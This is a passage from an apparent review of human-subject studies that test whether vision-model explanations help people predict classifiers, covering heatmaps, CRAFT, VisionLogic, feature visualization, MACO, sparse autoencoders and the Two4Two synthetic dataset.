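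In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new images. They could still look at the five examples, but the new images had no explanations, which rules out leakage. Depending on the group, the examples came with heatmaps from one of six methods, with no heatmap (the baseline), or with a map of the parts of the photograph that tend to catch the eye (the control). The control map does not depend on the classifier.

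In the wolf and fox scenarios, half the classifier's labels were wrong, so a participant who simply named the right animal would score 50%. The researchers didn't balance the leaves this way, because they didn't expect online workers to know any botany.

To be included in the analysis, participants had to get every test image right in a practice task about cats, pass a quiz on the instructions, and correctly label one image they had already studied in each session. The analysis covers 242 people for the wolves, 240 for the leaves and 241 for the foxes, or 63% of those recruited. The results therefore describe careful participants who had already shown they could use a heatmap.

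### Computing Utility-K

The Utility ratio is the accuracy of people who studied explanations divided by the accuracy of people who didn't. Utility-K is this ratio after participants have studied $K$ examples, where $K$ is 5, 10 and 15 at the end of the three sessions.

In the wolf scenario, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the labels in the three sessions. The baseline group predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are

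$$\frac{77.6}{55.7} = 1.39, \qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2} = 1.29, \qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9} = 1.34$$

and their average is 1.34. Colin and colleagues define the overall Utility as the area under the curve of these ratios, but the plain average reproduces the figure they published.

Utility is a ratio, so its highest possible value depends on the baseline. Perfect predictions would have given a Utility of 1.63 for the wolves and 1.67 for the foxes, but only 1.33 for the leaves, where people without heatmaps were already right about three quarters of the time. No method could have scored 1.34 on the leaves, as Grad-CAM did in another scenario. Utility scores can therefore be compared within a scenario but not between scenarios.

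### Which heatmaps helped

The table gives the overall Utility of each method. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the baseline.

| Heatmap method | How it rates a pixel or region | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last feature maps | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the class score when a patch covers the region | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
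| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over 80 noisy copies of the image | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a blank image to the real one | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | Size of the gradient at each pixel | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | Takes no account of the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

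The wolf result is the clearest evidence among these experiments that heatmaps can help. People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the classifier's labels correctly about 21 percentage points more often than people without heatmaps (p < 0.001). They also did far better than people shown the control map, so extra attention can't explain the gain. Without heatmaps, participants were right only 62.9% of the time in the last session, even though the rule was simply whether the image contained snow. The experiment supports the LIME result, using separate groups and a better measure.

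On the leaves, the gains were smaller, and different methods reached significance. Colin and colleagues suggest that each method suits features of a certain size. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can mark a patch of snow but not a leaf vein, whereas Saliency marks fine details but breaks a large background into specks. This explanation is plausible, but the leaf scores hardly support it. Saliency's score of 1.13 was significant and Grad-CAM's 1.10 was not, and such a small gap between groups of about 30 people could easily be chance. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one to beat the baseline significantly in two scenarios, but that conclusion depends on the same narrow differences.

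On the foxes, no method beat the baseline, and the groups didn't differ significantly overall. Grad-CAM, the best method for the wolves, had the lowest score. Participants without heatmaps were right about 60% of the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control map that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since the control groups scored only slightly below the baseline on the wolves and foxes and slightly above it on the leaves.

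### Three possible reasons for the fox result

One possible reason is that the fox heatmaps were unfaithful to the classifier. Colin and colleagues tested this with the deletion score, a common measure of faithfulness. A program erases pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them, starting with the highest, and records the class score after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these class scores, which is roughly their average. Suppose the class score goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 with one heatmap, and from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 with another. The averages are 0.35 and 0.60. The first heatmap does better because the pixels it ranked highest mattered most to the classifier. Colin and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. The calculation uses only the heatmap and the classifier, whereas localisation scores compare the heatmap with the position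 of the object.

The fox heatmaps did not stand out on this measure. In the wolf and leaf scenarios, some of the least useful methods scored among the best on faithfulness. Colin and colleagues describe the relation between faithfulness and usefulness as weak and possibly negative. Two other measures predicted usefulness no better. One of them, Insertion, starts from an image without content and adds the highest-ranked pixels first.

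The results are a good reason not to use the deletion score as a substitute for a test with people. The two could easily give different results, because erasing a few hundred scattered pixels may sharply lower the class score even if a person can't see any pattern in them. But the results don't establish that faithfulness makes heatmaps less useful, since each scenario has only six methods, and on the leaves their Utility scores all lie between 1.05 and 1.13.

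Another possible reason is that the heatmaps were too complex to understand. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how well each heatmap compresses as a JPEG file, since simpler patterns take up less space. They acknowledge that file size is only a rough guide to what people find complicated. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on the wolves, but the relation was inconclusive on the leaves. Complexity may therefore matter for some tasks, but it doesn't explain the failure on the foxes, where the heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others.

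They favour the explanation that the highlighted regions of the two foxes look too much alike. To test it, they cut out the patches that each heatmap marked as most important for the two classes and compared them with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal activations and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. On a scale where higher means more alike, the patches from the six methods scored 0.24 to 0.31 for the wolves and huskies, 0.28 to 0.44 for the leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across all methods and scenarios, greater similarity was associated with lower Utility.

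### Where the classifier looks and what it finds there

Based on this correlation, Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, however faithful and simple they are. A heatmap shows where the important evidence is but not what the classifier finds there. For the wolves, the location is enough, because anyone can see that the highlighted region is snow in one photograph and grass in another. But if the heatmaps for both foxes highlight the ears, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to a pointed tip, a broad base or something else.

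The argument makes sense, but the data only partly support it. In the leaf scenario, the regions that Integrated Gradients highlighted had a similarity of 0.411, slightly above every value for the foxes, yet the method still improved predictions significantly. A strict threshold therefore can't be right, at least with this measure of similarity.

It is also unclear what the similarity measure captures. In the wolf scenario, Grad-CAM has the lowest similarity and the highest Utility, and Utility never rises as similarity increases across the six methods. All six explained the same classifier, so these differences come from the heatmaps. A good heatmap for this classifier marks snow for wolves and grass for huskies, which look different. A poor one that marks fur for both produces patches that look alike. High similarity may therefore be a fixable fault of a particular heatmap rather than a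 limit that all heatmaps share.

The conclusion depends mainly on a comparison of only three scenarios, which differ in much more than similarity. The researchers gave the wolf classifier a rule that fits in one sentence. ResNet-50 learned to tell apart 1,000 classes, and its mistakes on foxes may have many unrelated causes. If no short rule describes those mistakes, people can't learn one from 15 examples, whatever explanations come with them.

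In a 2024 thesis, Fel, who worked on the experiments, suggests that either heatmaps reveal too little or the classifiers need to reason more like people. To address the second, Fel proposes a training method that rewards a classifier for relying on the same image regions as people, and reports that accuracy also rose. Repeating the fox test with a classifier trained this way would help decide between the two possibilities.

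### CRAFT and explanations by concept

If the earlier explanations failed because they left out the "what", explanations that include it should help with the foxes. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CRAFT*, using a method that finds concepts automatically. Several of them had also worked on the heatmap experiments.

CRAFT starts with images that the classifier gave the same label, including wrong ones, and cuts them into crops. It runs each crop through the network up to a chosen layer and puts the activations into a matrix $A$, with one row for each crop and one column for each neuron. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers whose product is close to $A$:

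$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of neurons that tend to be active together. Each row of $U$ gives how much of each concept one crop contains. Since neither matrix has negative entries, concepts can only add to each other, which makes them easier to interpret as parts of an image. The user sees the crops that contain the most of a concept and works out what they have in common. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the most of it and repeats the procedure at an earlier layer to split the concept into more specific ones.

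A concept that people recognise may not matter to the classifier, so CRAFT also measures importance. It multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the resulting class score $Y$. The importance of the concept is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

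The numerator measures how much the score varies, on average, when all concepts except $i$ stay fixed. If the score were $3M_{\text{snow}} + M_{\text{fur}}$, snow would get an index of 0.9 and fur 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight.

CRAFT makes a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap did not show why. CRAFT marked the ground as "dirt", which is common in photographs of the class "shovel", and the legs of the spacesuit as "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow.

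Fel and colleagues used the protocol of the heatmap experiments, with 22 to 32 people in each group. One group saw everything CRAFT produces, another saw only the concepts without their heatmaps, and a third saw concepts from ACE. ACE is an older method that cuts images into segments and clusters those with similar activations.

With CRAFT, people correctly predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the wolf classifier's labels in the three sessions. The resulting Utility of 1.53 is close to the maximum of 1.63 and well above Grad-CAM's 1.34. On the leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, barely more than the 1.13 of the best heatmaps. On the foxes, it scored 0.87 and ACE scored 0.78. In the last two fox sessions, people using CRAFT were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

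CRAFT's result on the foxes counts against the simple form of the "where, not what" argument, because participants given information about what the classifier had found did no better than people with heatmaps. The evidence isn't decisive, since CRAFT's concepts may have been too crude to show the relevant difference between two foxes. In a separate test of whether people can recognise the concepts at all, 73 volunteers had to pick the odd one out of five image crops, four of which shared a concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Most concepts were therefore coherent, but users still have to work out from a crop which aspect of an ear matters.

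The comparison with the baseline also has a weakness. The baseline figures are identical to those in the heatmap experiments, so Fel and colleagues evidently reused them instead of randomly assigning new participants to a group without explanations. They also accepted workers who had completed 5,000 tasks, whereas the earlier experiments had generally required 10,000 or a special qualification. Differences between the two sets of workers are unlikely to explain the rise from about 62% to 94% on the wolves, but they could explain the small gain on the leaves.

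### VisionLogic and a second test of CRAFT

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the comparison with new groups throughout, including a new baseline. Their own method starts from the last step of the classifier, where the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of features:

$$F_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j W_{cj}\, z_j(x)$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, $W_{cj}$ is its weight and $b_c$ is a constant. VisionLogic sorts the features by their contribution $W_{cj} z_j(x)$ to the predicted class and adds them one at a time until that class has the highest score. This usually takes few features, and the median for ResNet-50 was one.

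The program then looks for the part of the image that activates each selected feature. It draws boxes around the brightest areas of a heatmap made for that feature and blurs the image inside them. If the feature's activation stays above a threshold learned from other images of the class, the program extends the search to dimmer areas. It accepts the first set of boxes whose blurring brings the activation below the threshold.

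VisionLogic's intervention is better evidence of causes than a heatmap alone, but it is still limited. The blurring only has to switch off the feature, not change the label. The boxes are also large, covering a median of 46% of the image for ResNet-50. In a check on 100 images, the guided search succeeded for 90% of ResNet-50's selected features, but randomly placed boxes of about the same area succeeded for 81%, so blurring almost any large part of a photograph can evidently switch a feature off.

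Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people on Prolific, and 465 passed the screening. Images of otters and beavers replaced the leaf images, which were no longer available. Participants studied 5, 10 and 15 images in the three sessions, more than in the earlier experiments. The table compares the resulting Utility scores with those from the CRAFT experiment.

| Experiment | Explanation | Wolves | Leaves, or otters and beavers | Foxes |
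|---|---|---|---|---|
| By CRAFT's inventors | ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| By CRAFT's inventors | CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| By CRAFT's inventors | CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| By VisionLogic's inventors | ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| By VisionLogic's inventors | CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| By VisionLogic's inventors | VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic significantly improved people's predictions on the wolves (p = 0.03 against the baseline). On the otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.16). People without explanations were already right 89% of the time on this task, so the highest possible Utility was 1.13. VisionLogic cut the share of wrong predictions from 11% to 2%, which would be an impressive gain if it held up in larger groups than the 18 and 22 people tested.

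The most surprising result is CRAFT's fall on the wolves from 1.53 to 0.89, which may be due to the presentation. To treat the methods equally, Geng and colleagues showed all three types of explanation as boxes on the image, whereas the CRAFT paper had shown example crops and a heatmap for each concept. The images and participants also differed, and each team was testing its own method against a rival's. CRAFT's success on the wolves therefore depends on details that the two experiments didn't share, and a third team without a method of its own should repeat the test.

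Geng and colleagues also criticise Colin and colleagues for using analysis of variance, which assumes that scores within each group follow a bell curve. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so scores bunch up at the top when many participants come close to it. Geng and colleagues found this in their own data and switched to tests that compare ranks. The objection matters little for Grad-CAM's large gain on the wolves, but it is another reason for caution about the results on the leaves.

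Results did not improve in the fox case, where VisionLogic scored 0.98 and the five groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.058). Based on the spread of individual scores, VisionLogic probably changed accuracy by somewhere between a loss of 7 percentage points and a gain of 3, so a large benefit is unlikely.

However, this fox test was much easier than the original. People without explanations predicted 84% to 89% of the labels, compared with about 60% in the heatmap experiments. The extra examples may have helped them, or the test may have included fewer of the classifier's mistakes, in which case they could do well by naming the fox correctly. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether explanations can help people understand a classifier's failures. It also doesn't test the "where, not what" argument, because participants saw only boxes, which, like heatmaps, show where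 the evidence is.

A better test would use a classifier that follows a simple rule about regions that look alike, such as one that separates foxes only by the width of their ears. If people then failed with heatmaps but succeeded with concepts, the likely cause would be that heatmaps don't show what matters about a region. If they succeeded with both, people probably struggled with the original foxes because ResNet-50's mistakes follow no rule a person could learn from 15 photographs.

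## Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

In the experiments with wolves, leaves and foxes, people predicted the label of a new photograph. The causal criterion instead requires people to predict the effect of an intervention, and covering part of an image is one of the simplest interventions. A research group in Tübingen built such a test for feature visualization, a technique that shows what a single unit in a network responds to. Here, a unit is one feature map of a convolutional network, and its activation is the map's average value over all positions.

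### How feature visualization works

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone, whereas feature visualization changes the image and leaves the weights alone. The program starts with random noise, runs it through the trained network and reads off the activation $a(x)$ of the chosen unit. It then calculates how much the activation would rise if each pixel changed a little, and shifts every pixel a small step $\eta$ in the helpful direction:

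$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

This procedure is called gradient ascent. After a few hundred repetitions, the noise has become an image that activates the unit very strongly.

Without further guidance, the result is usually a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person. Designers therefore add regularisation, which steers the program away from unnatural images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal in a form equivalent to

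$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is large for unrealistic images, such as those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. A popular method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017 instead treats the image as a sum of waves and favours the broad ones over the fine ones. It also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly along the way, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

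Supporters of feature visualisation argue mainly that it isolates what causes a unit to respond. If all the photographs that strongly activate a unit show dogs' faces, nobody can tell from them whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes. A synthetic image optimised to activate the unit should contain a whole face only if the face raises the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to doubt this argument. The regularisation also shapes the image, so some of what people see may not come from the unit. And the image shows only what activates the unit most, which is not enough to describe how the unit responds to everything else.

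### Synthetic images against photographs

The Tübingen group had first tested whether these synthetic images help people. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten participants saw reference images that activated a unit in InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With synthetic references, they were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. With no references, they were close to the chance level of 50%.

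In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% and 65%. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and units the researchers had picked for clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones. These samples are small, but people also did better with photographs when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 260 participants, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

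However, this task doesn't require knowing what causes the unit to respond. If the references show dogs and one of the new photographs shows a dog, that photograph is probably the right answer, whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or leads. The better results with photographs therefore didn't refute the claim that synthetic images reveal causes. After reviewers and audiences commented on the experiment, the group designed a test of that claim.

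### Two copies of one photograph

Each question in the new test starts from a photograph $x$ that strongly activates the unit. The program covers a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, with the average colour of the pixels it hides, and repeats this at every position. It keeps the copy in which the unit's activation stays highest, $T_1(x)$, and the copy in which it falls lowest, $T_2(x)$. Participants then choose which image a machine "favours", a word used in the instructions to avoid technical language. The correct answer is $T_1(x)$.

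Both copies come from the same photograph, so the participant can no longer find the answer from general resemblance to the references. If the references show dogs in parks and the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, the participant has to decide whether the dog or the grass matters.

The researchers randomly chose 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1 and prepared ten sets of images for each unit. They tested 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and based the results on 250 who passed the quality checks, with 50 in each of five conditions. Each person answered 18 questions with one type of reference.

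| Condition | What participants saw besides the photograph and its two copies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Nine feature visualizations | 67% |
| Natural | Nine photographs that strongly activate the unit | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five such photographs and four feature visualizations | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Nine such photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | Nothing | 60% |

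The paper's abstract gives 68% for the synthetic images. The group without references did significantly worse than each of the four groups with references, which did not differ significantly from one another. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

Feature visualizations helped a little, with a Utility of about 1.12, but no more than photographs did. Photographs lost the large lead they had in the earlier task. Part of that lead may have come from whole photographs resembling each other, which doesn't help when both options are copies of the same photograph.

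### What 60% without references implies

People who knew nothing about the unit were still right 60% of the time, so the photographs themselves must contain clues. A network trained to recognise objects will often have units that respond to objects, and covering a patch of blue sky seldom affects them much. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple rules for guessing from the photographs alone. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, averaged over three researchers who judged where the main object was. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides the plainer area was also right 63% of the time, and a computer can follow that rule without human judgement.

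The main-object rule uses no information about the unit, yet it reached 70% when the three researchers decided by majority vote. That is more than the average participant achieved with any kind of reference, though the comparison is a little unfair because a vote cancels out individual mistakes.

The choice of baseline therefore changes the result a great deal. Feature visualizations appear to add 17 points if the comparison is with chance, but only 7 if it is with people who had no references. To see how little this is, suppose that the references settle the answer in a share $k$ of the questions and that participants otherwise do as well as the group without references:

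$$k + 0.60\,(1-k) = 0.67, \qquad k \approx 0.18$$

On this assumption, the references made the difference in fewer than one question in five. Even the 7 points may be slightly too high. Participants with references had to get every question in a practice round right before they could continue, while those without references did not, because their practice questions had no obvious answer. This screening may have made the group with references more attentive on average.

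Participants' accuracy also varied widely between units, which suggests that a visualization can be informative about one unit and useless for another. They did well on a few units, such as one that apparently responds to yellow and black, but scored near or just above chance on most and clearly below it on one. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

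### Whether this amounts to causal understanding

Zimmermann and colleagues reason that someone who understands what causes an activation should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. That seems right, but their test covers only a small part of causal understanding. A square of this size can hide a dog's eyes and much of its face, so someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes and someone who thinks it responds to faces will usually give the same answer. Since feature visualization is supposed to separate such cases, the test could fail to measure the method's main advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the square limit its precision. Smaller patches, or edits that change only the eyes, would make the test fairer.

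The square is also an odd thing to add to a photograph, and might itself throw the network off. To check, the researchers compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering, and they agreed for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the squares didn't throw the network off completely, although the check looked at the final labels and not the units in the experiment.

This task also doesn't fully test the causal criterion, which is about the classifier's output. Even a participant who always predicts correctly which copy activates a unit more doesn't know whether the label would change, because the unit may contribute to hundreds of classes or hardly matter for any of them.

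### MACO and the recognition of whole classes

Olah's method works poorly on deeper networks, where it fills the image with fine-grained noise, according to Fel and colleagues, several of whom also developed CRAFT. They propose an alternative called MACO (magnitude constrained optimization). Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs, $r$, and lets gradient ascent change only the phases $\varphi$:

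$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ crops it at random and adds some noise. The image can't contain more fine detail than an average photograph, so the penalty $\lambda R(x)$ is no longer needed. Fixing the magnitudes makes the image only slightly less legible, because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

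When Fel and colleagues left out the cropping and the noise for one vision transformer, the images reached a class score of 11.7 instead of about 5 but looked less like natural photographs. The image that activates the network most is therefore not the one that people find easiest to read.

To test MACO, Fel and colleagues analysed the answers of 174 people, after excluding 17 who had done significantly worse than chance. The participants chose between two covered copies of a photograph, as in the Tübingen experiment. Some saw MACO images as references, with or without a mask that fades out unimportant areas. Others saw images made with Olah's method, and the rest saw no references. The units came from VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

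In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. Even participants without references were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. So in the main experiment, the researchers made that square cover a different object or another part of the same object. Comparing scores across such experiments can be misleading, since the score without references can range from 60% to 83% depending on the units and the position of the squares.

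Fel and colleagues report their results in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Compared with no references, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.92 without the mask and by 0.69 with it (both p < 0.0001). Someone who would be right 60% of the time without help would be right about 79% and 75% of the time, respectively, with these gains. Olah's method raised the log-odds by about 0.26, which would bring the same person to 66%, but this gain was not significant.

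MACO's gain is large but hard to interpret, because the units came from the output layer and each stood for a whole class, such as peacock or broccoli. A participant who recognises broccoli in the visualization knows which object should stay uncovered. They could have learned the same from the word "broccoli", but no group received the class name or ordinary photographs. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise more in MACO's images than in the older ones. It did not test whether MACO would beat photographs, or help with hidden units that have no name.

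### Larger models and slightly harder questions

Of the three networks in the MACO experiment, the vision transformer was the hardest for participants to predict. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) had already compared networks more systematically. There was some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, since a network with more units could give each feature its own unit. The study compared nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The experiment covered 767 units and had more than 1,900 participants. They did the earlier task of choosing between two whole photographs, so the study tested prediction without an intervention.

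People who were given photographs as references scored around 80% for all the models. No model was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs.

Making the questions harder had a much larger effect. The standard questions used photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activation. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel instead used photographs from around the 99th percentile. These still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it dropped almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the few images that activate a unit most and knew little about how it responds to the rest. This seems an even more serious problem for feature visualization than the finding that photographs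 clearly helped people more, because a classifier in use mostly processes ordinary images.

The task itself also inflates the scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the options. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the same transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves gains of 23 and about 26 points, which reverses the order of the two models. The general finding that scale brings no large improvement can still hold, but small differences between models in such experiments mean little unless each model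 has its own baseline.

### Features that share units

All the experiments on hidden units described so far assume that each feature corresponds to a single unit, so that one unit stands for stripes and another for fur. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel state this assumption and point out that it can't be entirely wrong, because people did better than chance, but that this result doesn't rule out other ways of encoding features.

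Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, a particular combination of activations. In a layer with only two units, for example, stripes might produce the activations (5, 0), fur (0, 5), and wheels (5, 5). The photographs that activate the first unit most will then show both striped things and cars. No visualization of that unit alone can distinguish them, but someone who looks at both units can, because the second unit's activation is 0 for stripes and 5 for wheels.

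A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions automatically. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. An encoder turns the list of activations $e$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries should be zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

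The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative entries to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while using as few entries of $z$ as it can. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Another version simply keeps the $K$ largest entries. Colin and colleagues, for example, kept 38 of 7,680 features for each patch of an image.

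The preference for few features is necessary because the activations can be ambiguous. In the example with two units, (5, 5) could mean wheels, or stripes and fur together. A sparse autoencoder will tend to represent it as wheels because this takes one feature instead of two, which is right for a photograph of a car but wrong for one of a tiger. Sparse features are therefore a guess about how the network organises its information, and training does not guarantee that people will understand them.

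### Tests of sparse autoencoders in 2026

Colin and colleagues tested such features with people, recruiting about 440 participants and analysing data from 377. The features came from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were "foundation models", general-purpose networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 that learn from large collections without class labels. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it responded in those photographs. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, and others described the feature in words.

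The clicking task closely resembles the test with covered squares. The heatmap used for scoring comes from RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. Participants thus had to find the region that matters, choosing from the whole photograph instead of two squares. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50 out of 100. For example, if the average is higher than the activation of 70% of the pixels, a click on a spot higher than 85% of them is halfway from the average to the top and scores 75.

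The median score was 86 for the larger of the two transformers trained on labelled images. The four foundation models, all of similar size, scored between 71 and 80, and their features were also harder to describe. Models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to have more understandable features, but features that responded in a small, compact area were easier to understand. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

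These scores are encouraging, but the 50 mark comes from a formula, not from people who clicked without explanations. Someone who just clicked on the main object might score well above 50, as people without references scored above chance in the Tübingen experiment. Every feature came from a sparse autoencoder, so the results don't show whether such features are easier to understand than single units.

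*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse features with single units, though without human participants. It used bird photographs and activations from the last layer of a DINO model. Sparse features scored higher than single units (0.35 against 0.28) in an automated test in which a language model described each feature and predicted its activation. They scored slightly lower on monosemanticity, which measures how alike the images that activate a feature are. Across many autoencoders, most of the common quality measures did not agree with one another.

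Chiaburu and colleagues also tested two features in a study of 21 people, 16 of whom gave usable answers. Most participants correctly named the features as branches and water. They then predicted how strongly each feature would respond in 16 parts of each new photograph. The average correlation between their predictions and the true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Naming a feature correctly is evidently not enough to predict its responses precisely, though two features are too few to say how common this is.

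Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used existing human labels, such as "striped belly", and no participants. They first found the features that best matched each label. An image generator then produced counterfactual images in which, for example, a bird's plain breast had become spotted while everything else stayed the same. The matched features should respond to the change:

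$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features for the new attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the old attribute. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50%, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

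For one type of autoencoder, larger versions matched the bird labels better but responded much less reliably when the attribute changed. A feature can therefore correlate with spots in ordinary photographs without responding to the spots themselves. Photographs of dogs' faces pose the same problem for a human observer. Klotz and colleagues also found that the monosemanticity score barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations, which is a good reason to give it little weight when comparing sparse features with single units.

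Editing an image shows whether the change affects a feature, but the feature must also affect what the model does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of images that strongly activate a feature may not establish that it affects the model, and cites earlier work calling for controlled interventions on the features themselves. For example, a researcher can switch a feature off inside the network and see whether the label changes. Participants in the 2026 studies predicted where a feature would respond or said what it meant, and neither task required them to predict a label.

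## Finding which attributes a classifier uses, with synthetic images

Researchers can rarely be certain which attributes of a photograph a classifier relies on, because covering part of the photograph removes that part's colour, shape and texture together. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues avoided this problem by training a classifier on computer-generated images (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022). They could vary a single attribute, such as colour, and measure how the output changed. They then tested whether 240 people could work out which attributes the classifier used.

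Three of the researchers had built the generator that made the images. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, give two reasons for not using photographs. First, people know different amounts about what a photograph shows. In the cat and horse experiment, some participants reasoned about riding equipment. Second, pasting objects onto new backgrounds, as an earlier dataset did, can produce odd images. A dog in a bamboo forest looks odd enough to confuse people or make them suspect the background.

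### Two invented animals

Two4Two draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always sticks out, while the other pair points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. A number from 0 to 1 sets this second pair's position. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so legs between 0.48 and 0.52 could belong to either animal. The program also sets the colours of the animal and background, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's location, rotation and bending.

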